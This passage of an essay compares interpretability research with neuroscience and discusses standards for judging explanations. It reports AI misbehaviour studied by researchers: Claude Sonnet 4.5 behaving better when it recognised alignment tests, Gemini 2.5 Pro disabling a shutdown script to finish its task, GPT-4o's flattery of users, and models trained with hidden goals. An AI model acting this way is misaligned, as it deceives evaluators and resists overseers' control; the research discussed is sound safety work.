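A researcher who uses only one kind of patching could miss parts of a circuit that another kind would reveal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a rule from Heimersheim and Nanda about two kinds. *Noising* puts a value from a corrupted input into a normal run, and *denoising* puts a normal value into a corrupted run. If 1 is the normal input to the OR gate and 0 the corrupted one, noising A changes nothing because B still works, while denoising A restores the output. With an AND gate, which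 needs both units, noising A would break the output and denoising A alone wouldn't restore it.

Realists need this strategy to work, since they can't claim to have found a network's true algorithm if the evidence fits several. So far it has worked mainly where researchers already knew what to look for. The XOR search used interchange interventions and still found 159 perfect matches. In large networks, one part may back up another only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose the backup. General standards for good explanations may not settle the choice either, since the two smaller circuits in the OR gate are equally simple and accurate.

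Better interventions also raise the problem of the patching illusion again. To separate A from B, we have to create a state that no input produces, with one unit at 1 and the other at 0. The illusory patch in the toy network does the same, because that network's second unit is 0 on every normal input. Realists who count the redundancy of A and B as a discovery but the dormant pathway as an illusion can reply that A and B both vary in normal use, while the toy network's second unit never does. That reply assumes that the units are the network's real parts. If we instead describe the toy network by the sum and difference of its first two units, both of those vary in normal use too.

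## What neuroscience learned from the same questions

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about what single neurons stand for and whether explanations of behaviour should be about single neurons at all. They disagree even though they seem to start with an advantage over interpretability researchers, because a neuron is a separate cell and nobody has to argue that it is a real part. They also have a longer record of methods whose convincing results turned out to show something else.

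### Naming a neuron after its peak

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. A *tuning curve* plots the neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Researchers commonly name a neuron after the stimulus at the peak of its curve. But, as *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* points out, many studies have noted that similar stimuli are easiest to tell apart where the curve is steep.

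Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for a vertical line, 48 times for a line tilted by 5°, 30 times at 20° and 23 times at 25°. A 5° change alters the rate by only 2 spikes per second near the peak, but by 7 on the slope between 20° and 25°. The neuron's firing rate is therefore a poor guide to small tilts from vertical, although most people would call it a neuron for vertical lines. Labels that researchers write from an SAE latent's top examples have the same weakness, because they describe only the peak.

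The curve also depends on which property the experimenter chose to vary. Neuroscientists traditionally describe certain cells in the visual cortex as edge detectors. Baker and colleagues point out that correlations alone can't show whether such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The term *grandmother cell* means a neuron that responds to one specific, complex thing. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces this famous idea to a joke in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, about a fictional surgeon who removed all of a patient's brain cells for his mother and then moved on to grandmothers. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had independently proposed something similar, which he called gnostic units.

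Researchers found neurons that looked like this in people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight of these patients. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects. The team noted which pictures caused a response, and in a later session showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had caused one.

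In one patient, a neuron in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It barely responded to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. A face and a written name share no simple visual property, so this neuron's response must depend on something more abstract.

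A third recording, which mixed signals from several nearby neurons, showed responses to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient took the building to be. This is better evidence of misrepresentation than the frog that snaps at a pellet, because the patient's own answer reveals the mistake independently of the neurons. Visual similarity between the buildings might also explain the responses, but the same recording showed a response to the words "Sydney Opera" and none to "Eiffel Tower".

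Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless denied that they had found grandmother cells, and repeated the denial in the title of a later paper, *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). Some of the neurons responded to more than one person or object, and the researchers had time to show each patient only a tiny fraction of the things the patient might recognise. They were also suspicious of how quickly they had found pictures that made the neurons respond.

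We can test that suspicion with a rough calculation. Suppose a person recognises 10,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one. A session with 94 pictures would then have less than a 1% chance of including the right one for a given cell. The team recorded 993 units (single neurons or small groups that the electrode couldn't separate), so it should have found about nine that responded to anything, but it found 132. The team chose some of the pictures to suit each patient, which would raise the expected number, but probably not by that much.

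Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, did the calculation properly with a larger set of recordings. They estimated that a typical cell responds to about 0.5% of the things a person can recognise. For someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is 50 to 150 things per cell. Seeing any one thing would activate about five million of the region's billion or so neurons. They regard these figures as upper limits, because electrodes tend to miss neurons that stay silent and patients saw mostly familiar things.

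The Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow the next day. A defender of grandmother cells could say that it stands for the women of *Friends*, but if defenders widen the label to fit each new response, no response can show that the label is wrong. Some researchers have continued to defend the idea, including Roy (2013), who argues in *An extension of the localist representation theory* that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. Barwich thinks the concept failed without anyone disproving it, because nobody had settled what would count as a grandmother cell. It was unclear, for example, whether such a cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether a familiar smell should activate it as well as a face.

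### Neurons without a tidy label

Experimenters who look for neurons they can label clearly tend to ignore the rest. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and following rules, respond to combinations of a task's rule, the object on the screen and the stage of the trial. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti and colleagues analysed such neurons in monkeys that had to remember sequences of two objects. In one analysis, they altered the recordings so that no single neuron revealed a given aspect of the task, such as which of two tests the monkey was about to take. They could still decode that aspect from the whole population.

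They also argued that mixed responses make the next step of a computation easier. Suppose a monkey should look left if either the rule or the picture has the value 1, but not both. One neuron fires for the rule and another for the picture. A later neuron that only adds up weighted inputs can't compute the answer from these two. It can if a third neuron fires only when both values are 1:

| Rule | Picture | Mixed neuron | Rule + picture − 2 × mixed | Look left? |
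|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Many different mixtures let later neurons compute many different answers. Rigotti and colleagues measured the variety of mixtures by the number of dimensions that the population's activity occupied, and found that this number fell on trials when the monkeys made mistakes. This links the mixtures to performance, although distraction might have caused both the drop and the mistakes.

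Later studies found that the amount of mixing varies between neurons and can change with learning. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond only to a number or only to a decision, alongside mixed ones. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, activity started out high-dimensional, with randomly mixed neurons, and became simpler and more structured as the animals learned a task over several days. The structured activity then helped them apply the rule to new stimuli. The best arrangement may depend on how well the animal knows the task, because mixed codes keep many distinctions available but simpler ones make it easier to generalise.

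Artificial networks have such neurons too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that about 22% of units in a recurrent network trained to attend to either colour or motion responded to both the task rule and the stimulus. SAEs are meant to undo such mixing, but Rigotti and colleagues' argument suggests that some mixtures exist because later steps need them. If so, the network may use a latent for "red triangle" even when it also has separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

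### Three games and a microprocessor

It is hard to check whether any of these methods explain the brain, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience's tools to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that tracks each of its roughly 3,500 transistors, the tiny switches that compute. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

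Neuroscientists often study what happens when disease, injury or an experimenter damages part of a brain. Jonas and Kording copied this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. All three games did in 1,565 cases, and none did in 1,560. Two games failed in another 200 cases, and only one failed in 186.

The experiment shows that each of these last 186 transistors is needed to start a particular game, but it would be misleading to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors, *Space Invaders* transistors and so on, because no part of the chip is dedicated to any game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and programs combine these operations. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 into the last column when two large numbers are added. If only *Donkey Kong* adds such numbers before its first frame, only *Donkey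 Kong* will fail without that transistor. The label "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would then fit every result from the three games, but would probably not fit a fourth.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Jonas and Kording drew tuning curves for transistors and found some whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel the chip had displayed. They show five of these transistors, and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting the brightness. The curves probably reflect differences between stages of the game.

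They also used a method that, like an SAE, describes activity as a sum of a few components. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the chip, but they explain little about how it fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what an engineering student would learn. More data wouldn't have helped, because the simulation already records everything.

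One can object to the comparison because a small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved, and because a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. A more specific objection is that the games are software. The same hardware runs whatever program it receives, so no search of the hardware could have found a part devoted to *Donkey Kong*. Brains and neural networks store at least some of what they have learned in their connections, so we might learn more by removing parts of them. However, a language model also uses the same weights for very different tasks, depending on the prompt. A part that seems to be "for" the task in one set of prompts may do a more general job, like the transistor that carries a 1.

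A critic could also say that good neuroscientists don't apply their tools so blindly. They start from a hypothesis and design a task to isolate one operation. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods. They think the lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. They also think that if they hadn't already known that processors contain adders, they could have learned what to look for from a theory that predicted them. Their results are a warning about what the tools find without such a theory.

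### Reading the mind from a scan

Brain imaging studies usually ask people to do something, such as read or remember, and look for regions that become more active. In *reverse inference*, researchers start with an active region and conclude that the person is engaged in the mental process they associate with it. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) argues that this reasoning is not deductively valid but can still provide some evidence. The evidence is stronger when the region responds more selectively to that process.

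His example was Broca's area, which many people think of as a language region. In BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, it was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language, or 19%. It was also active in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, or 8.5%. By Bayes' rule, seeing it active multiplies the odds that a task involves language by

$$\frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{language})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{no language})}=\frac{0.191}{0.085}\approx 2.3$$

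Someone who started out 50% confident that language was involved would become 69% confident, while someone who started at 10% would reach only about 20%. Poldrack advised caution with reverse inference, especially when a region's selectivity is weak or unknown.

People make the same inference when they conclude that a model is being deceptive because a latent labelled "deception" is active. Suppose the latent fires on 90% of deceptive answers and only 1% of honest ones. It is then far more selective than Broca's area, and its firing multiplies the odds of deception by 90. But if only one answer in a thousand is deceptive, about 92% of the answers it fires on are still honest. Researchers could measure how often the latent fires on honest answers by running the model on many of them. Measuring how often it fires on deceptive ones is harder, because researchers first have to establish which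 answers are deceptive without relying on the latent.

Researchers have to agree that a brain region is active before they can interpret its activity. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles (*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, 2020). Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a certain region rose with the size of a possible gain, and answered yes or no to each.

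No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported support, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended heavily on which team's report they read. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on a given hypothesis.

The yes-or-no answers exaggerate the disagreement. Many teams produced similar maps of brain activity but reached different conclusions, partly because they smoothed the images or set their thresholds differently. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found considerable agreement about which regions were active. They recommend analysing the same data in several ways and reporting all the results. This would help in interpretability too, where choices such as an SAE's size or the kind of patching can change the answer.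 A similar study could ask many teams whether a certain layer of the same model stores a certain fact, for example.

### Do neuroscientists agree on what a representation is?

Researchers who agree about the data can still disagree about how to describe them. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short descriptions of how a brain responded to a stimulus. They asked whether it was appropriate to say, for example, that the response represented the stimulus, carried information about it or was about it. The three groups gave similar answers. But the participants seemed unsure which responses were representations, and preferred purely causal descriptions, such as that the brain responds to the stimulus.

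Favela and Machery consider reforming the concept of representation or even abandoning it. Their results don't require either change, since a researcher could have a clear concept and still want more information than a short description contains. The participants may also have had different projects in mind. Baker and colleagues describe three common uses of the word "representation". Some researchers call any internal state that carries information about something a representation of it. Others also require the information to be useful, or to be in a form that the rest of the system could use. The strictest use requires that the system actually use the information. A rat's brain might carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help it find food. On the first use the rat represents the texture, and on the third it may not. The claim that a language model represents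 something is just as ambiguous unless its author says which use they mean.

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), Romain Brette criticized a related idea, that a neuron "encodes" a property because its firing varies with that property, as neuroscientists often say. His first objection is that the variation depends on conditions the experimenter has fixed. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times for a bright vertical line, and 10 times for either a faint vertical line or a bright tilted one. If the experimenter shows only bright lines, the neuron seems to encode the angle. Outside the experiment, where brightness also varies, 10 spikes could mean that the line is tilted or that it is faint.

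One reply is that the brain reads many neurons together. If a second neuron fires 5 times for the faint vertical line and 20 times for the bright tilted one, the two neurons together distinguish the lines. The idea of a code then holds, but only for a population of neurons under a range of conditions. The objection also applies to probes and manifolds that researchers find by varying one word in a fixed sentence.

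Brette also argued that a code means something only to someone who already knows what its symbols refer to. The experimenter can compare spikes with the stimulus, but the rest of the brain has only the spikes. Philosophers who explain a signal's meaning by its function can reply that the neurons receiving it don't need to know what it means, as long as learning has adjusted them to respond to it successfully.

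His last objection is that a code suggests a sequence from stimulus to signal to decoder, whereas neurons constantly act on one another and on the body, whose movements change what the senses receive. This objection is weaker for language models, because a transformer's layers do run in sequence while it processes a token. Feedback enters mainly when the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

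Some neuroscientists suspect that the trouble lies in the list of mental functions they are trying to locate. A region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responds more to written words than to checkerboards, and many researchers call it the visual word form area. It also responds during other tasks, such as naming pictures, so in 2005 Price and Friston suggested a more general label, such as "sensorimotor integration", that would fit its role in all of them. But a label general enough to cover everything a region does may not help researchers predict how it will respond during the next task. Michael Anderson argued in *After Phrenology* (2014) that most regions take part in many functions, and that psychologists should expect to revise their categories.

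Beam and colleagues (2021) tried to build a better list of mental functions from data, using the texts and results of nearly 20,000 imaging articles to group functions by the brain circuits that accompany them. In articles they had set aside, their links between functions and circuits held up better than those from existing expert frameworks. This was a real test, but the words in those articles, and the experiments they describe, came from researchers who already thought in the old categories. SAEs avoid part of this problem by finding latents before anyone names them, though the old categories come back when a person or a language model writes the labels.

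### What changes when the system is a network

Some of these difficulties come from working with living brains. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded fewer than a thousand units in a region with about a billion neurons, in sessions of about half an hour, and doctors decided where the electrodes went. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron in a network. They can also run the network on billions of words, so they have a much better chance of finding the other 50 to 150 things a neuron responds to. The same input normally produces the same activations, so they don't need to average over noisy trials.

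Researchers can also damage one copy of a network and compare it with an intact one, whereas a brain may reorganise itself in the weeks after an injury. They can save copies of a network throughout training, then train it again from the start on different data. The study of monkeys learning a task could track changes in their neurons, but it couldn't return the same animals to their untrained state and train them differently. Researchers can also compare a trained network with an untrained one, which is a closer control than the dead salmon used in brain imaging.

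But Jonas and Kording had nearly all these advantages with their chip, and they still found *Donkey Kong* transistors. We can't learn from complete recordings alone which property a neuron's response is about, or from exact interventions alone whether a part does one specific job or a general one that this task happens to need. Even with perfect access, we would still have to work out which units to study. Reverse inference also remains risky, because its reliability depends on how common the suspected process is among the cases people will actually meet.

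Many researchers think the methods are worth carrying over anyway. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that people should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, by combining methods for breaking a system into functions, locating those functions and testing them with interventions. Kästner and Crook want to know how the whole system works, because explanations of single decisions don't let us predict what it will do in new situations.

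Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, which matches images with text. If an apple has a label that reads "phone", CLIP may classify it as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, much like the Halle Berry neuron. These neurons explain why a written label can override the object, and Kästner and Crook say the neurons make such mistakes easy to predict. Nobody could test the Halle Berry neuron's role in the patient's behaviour as directly. The case shows that studying single neurons can be useful, but it doesn't show that most neurons are like these.

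The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) use this distinction to separate research on what a network represents from research on what it does with those representations. A probe that finds parts of speech is an example of the first, and a circuit that outputs the name "Mary" is an example of the second. Davies and Khakzar also compare the search for the input that most activates a neuron with the search for gnostic cells, and warn that both rely on the assumption that each concept has its own neuron. Large models have millions of neurons, and researchers have no agreed way to choose which ones to study.

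Neuroscientists also have some advantages over interpretability researchers. Human brains share much of their anatomy, so a finding about one person's hippocampus is a reasonable guide to another's. Neurons with the same number in two different language models don't correspond to each other, and developers replace their models every few months. People can also say what they see. The team studying the Sydney Opera House response learned of the patient's mistake from the patient, but researchers still have to check a language model's account of its own internal states.

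## When an explanation is good enough to accept

Researchers can't compare their explanation of a language model with a known correct one, so they need another standard for accepting it. Realists want the explanation to match the algorithm the network runs. Others look for the qualities of a good scientific theory, and some ask only whether the explanation helps with a practical task.

### The algorithm the network runs

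In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the realist standard. They argue that a network that generalizes to new inputs must have learned structure from its training data, so its internal steps are already an explanation of its outputs. On their view, the researcher's job is to extract that explanation.

Suppose a network multiplies a number by 9 by adding the number to 8 times itself, and a researcher says that it subtracts the number from 10 times itself. This account gives the right output every time, so it is *behaviourally faithful*. To be *explanatorily faithful*, its steps would have to match the network's activations at each layer, but when the input is 7, the network's intermediate value is 56 and the researcher's is 70.

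The best argument that researchers can meet this standard is that they have complete access to the network, so if they fail to find the algorithm, it isn't because they lack data.

Even with complete access, realists have to assume that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture. Several algorithms may also fit the same network. And Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for, because a maximally precise account would include a lot of noise. Realism therefore gives researchers a goal but no criterion for deciding when an explanation is good enough.

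### Valid explanations and good ones

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more practical test. They count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it is about the network itself, and not about the prompts or software around it.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
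- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

A printout of every multiplication a network performs meets all four conditions, but nobody would learn much from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore rank valid explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The three they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that was unavailable when the explanation was devised) and being hard to vary.

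Simplicity can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same explanations differently. Naming one latent out of about a million takes 20 bits, and so does naming two out of about a thousand. The first description is simpler if we count the latents named, but the two are equally simple if we count bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer bits, partly because penalizing description length discourages needless feature splitting in SAEs.

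The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter is easy to vary, because another goddess would do just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because every detail is needed to explain the seasons. Formally, an explanation *E* is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

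where *k*(*E*) is its complexity. Suppose an explanation takes 10 bits to state and gives the data a probability of ⅛. With logarithms to base 2, it scores −3 − 10 = −13. Adding an exception that takes 4 bits and raises the probability to ¼ gives −2 − 14 = −16. Dropping a clause that takes 2 bits, and without which the probability is only 1/64, gives −6 − 8 = −14. Both changes make the explanation worse. By contrast, researchers can often add latents to an SAE or alter some of them with little effect on the model's output.

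*Unification* is the virtue of tying separate observations together. When an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½, the probability of both is ¼ if it treats them as independent and ½ if it implies that they always occur together.

### The virtues applied to a small network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied a kind of network that two teams had explained differently. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that it represents shuffles as matrices and multiplies them, while Stander and colleagues had concluded that its neurons sort shuffles into sets, such as all those that move a certain card to a certain place.

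Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both findings. In their main example, a circuit uses five evenly spaced vectors, and each shuffle's matrix moves these vectors onto one another much as the shuffle moves the cards. A neuron that follows one vector responds the same way to every shuffle that sends that vector to the same place, which is why neurons seem to sort shuffles into sets. The circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, 25 in all. It also treats all shuffles alike, so if an ideal version gets one of the 14,400 possible inputs right, it gets them all right.

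To test this explanation, they turned it into a *compact proof*, a guarantee of the network's accuracy that takes less work than trying every input. A program builds the ideal version of the network and calculates how far the correct answer's score is above the next-highest score. It then calculates the most that the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 3 and the real network could reduce it by at most 2, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 4, the proof can't guarantee a correct answer for that input.

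They trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors, even though all 100 had matched both earlier teams' observations.

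| Virtue | How well the five-vector explanation does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Well for about half of the networks |
| Simplicity | Fairly well, since it makes the accuracy check about three times faster |
| Unification | Very well, since one structure accounts for both earlier findings |
| Fruitfulness | Some promise: it explains why networks prefer this kind of matrix to another of the same size, which would need 100 neurons, but Chughtai and colleagues had already reported the preference |
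| Hard to vary | Well: without some of the pairs, the proof fails |

The proof also revealed gaps that interventions had missed. Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by intervening on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where the explanation couldn't hold, the results still supported it. But a weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be right but badly translated into a program.

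One objection to the virtues is that nobody has said how to weigh one against another, so we can't calculate whether a simple explanation that fits half the networks is better than a complicated one that fits them all. It is also unclear why simplicity should be a sign of truth here, since training rewards a network for low loss, not for being easy to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs especially promising, but Jaburi helped develop them. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees from them for much larger models.

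### Google DeepMind turns to practical tasks

Another standard is what researchers can do with an explanation. In March 2025, Smith (who also wrote the essay on the strong feature hypothesis), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task they had expected to suit SAEs. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested the probes on different datasets and on unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

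An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in activation space, so it might learn accidental cues in the training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to avoid such cues and do better on unfamiliar prompts. Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe with one latent couldn't fit the training data, and one with about 20 could but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

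The SAEs helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such accidental cues about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative. SAEs did no better at steering. AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, is subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

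Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority because they thought that if SAEs were a great advance, someone should have found more tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They didn't conclude that SAEs were useless.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this approach into a general policy. Under this policy, researchers should judge their work by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal, and try the simplest methods first. In the main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in alignment tests because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The result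 needs some caution because steering can have side effects that look like the behaviour researchers want to uncover.

Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

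### Does a better score mean better understanding?

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that improving a model's score on a task is different from understanding the model. If researchers keep only the projects that beat simpler methods, they may drop work that taught them something about the model.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a more specific objection to the harmful-intent experiment. He argued that even if an SAE captured everything in the activations perfectly, a probe using a few of its latents might not generalise to new data better than an ordinary probe. The experiment tests whether simple classifiers generalise well, which is a different question from whether the SAE captures what is in the activations. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap still suggests the SAEs lacked the right concepts. He added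 that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of policy.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested why both could be right. The model might have its own concept that only roughly matches the benchmark's "harmful intent" label. An ordinary probe would match the benchmark's labels better, but a latent for the model's own concept might better predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses. Comparing how well the two predict refusals would be a fairer test of what SAEs are meant to find.

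Google DeepMind's main reply to such objections is that researchers easily fool themselves when they have no task to check their understanding against. In 2024 the team tried to make SAEs copy activations more accurately, but nobody could say how a given error affected an SAE's usefulness, so the team learned little from the improvements. The team also says that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can use their explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

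This is a good reply when the task is to predict something that rival explanations would get wrong. It is weaker when the task is only to classify prompts, because a probe can detect harmful requests without showing how the model handles them. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector might score well by catching only models that openly plan to lie.

Tasks can also narrow research too early. Another commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind allows for exploration out of curiosity, but recommends looking for a task after about two weeks. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores for longer and often uses a task only as a final check.

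### Are networks too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the search for mechanisms is mistaken from the start. They compare a neural network with the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They also doubt that a model with a terabyte of weights has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If a kilobyte of text could capture what the model does, they argue, people could have built a far smaller model. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

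Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. In one project, researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled a particular task, but those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to control the model.

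Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size is strong against a short, complete explanation of a whole model, but much weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour, since one sentence was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. A short explanation also doesn't have to contain everything needed to build the system. We can learn a lot about a gas from its temperature and pressure, but nobody could make the gas from them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree, since they favour high-level descriptions. But a direction that supposedly controls honesty needs testing as much as a circuit does.

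*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers several such doubts. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is only mildly reassuring, because engineers also designed the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, and the tools of neuroscience still gave misleading results.

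Potts's examples of practical success are better evidence. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method for tracing a network's decisions. Later, research on *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another kind of language model. Potts's definition of interpretability also includes less formal studies of how networks behave, which makes the record look stronger than it would if he counted only circuits and SAEs.

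Potts concedes more on safety, where he said in August 2025 that he still had no success story. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, soon after he said this, is a candidate for a success story because it revealed behaviour that ordinary tests had missed, but it relied on one direction and very little understanding of the mechanism.

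### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can check a method directly if they put the answer into the network themselves. In one exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it without being told what it was. SAEs helped them, but Marks later said that searching text by meaning, without looking inside the model, had also worked well, so the exercise doesn't show that SAEs are necessary for finding a planted goal.

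Google DeepMind's researchers use models with planted behaviour, but they warn that such models can have quirks that ordinary models lack. A goal added deliberately in one stage of training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually, so a method's failure to find a planted goal is more informative than its success. If a method misses a planted goal, it gives little reassurance when it finds nothing in an ordinary model.

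Other researchers build networks to carry out an algorithm they already know, so they can check every step of an explanation. This is the closest anyone can get to testing the realist standard directly. But whoever writes the algorithm gives it tidy variables that trained networks may not have. Success on one network may also carry over poorly to others. The card-shuffling networks had the same design and learned the same simple task, yet an explanation that was right for one often failed for another with different starting weights.

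### When the explanation is written in plain English

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, training Claude to turn activations into readable text instead of an SAE's sparse code. Researchers no longer have to label latents separately, and a sentence can express a whole belief rather than just a topic, for example that a request is a test.

The text may still describe something that isn't in the activation. Yogesh quotes two limitations that Anthropic acknowledges: nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the model that writes the text might infer things the activation doesn't contain. Suppose a model reads about an unlikely office scandal, and its activation represents only that the story is implausible. The model that writes the text might have learned that implausible stories are often tests, and write that the first model suspects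 a test. Such statements would often be correct, but they would be wrong when the first model hadn't become suspicious, which is when researchers most need them to be accurate.

As a simple control, researchers could give another model the prompt without the activation and ask it to guess what the first model is thinking. If its guesses are as accurate as the reports, the reports may contain nothing from the activation. They could also intervene to remove the first model's suspicion and see whether the report changes.

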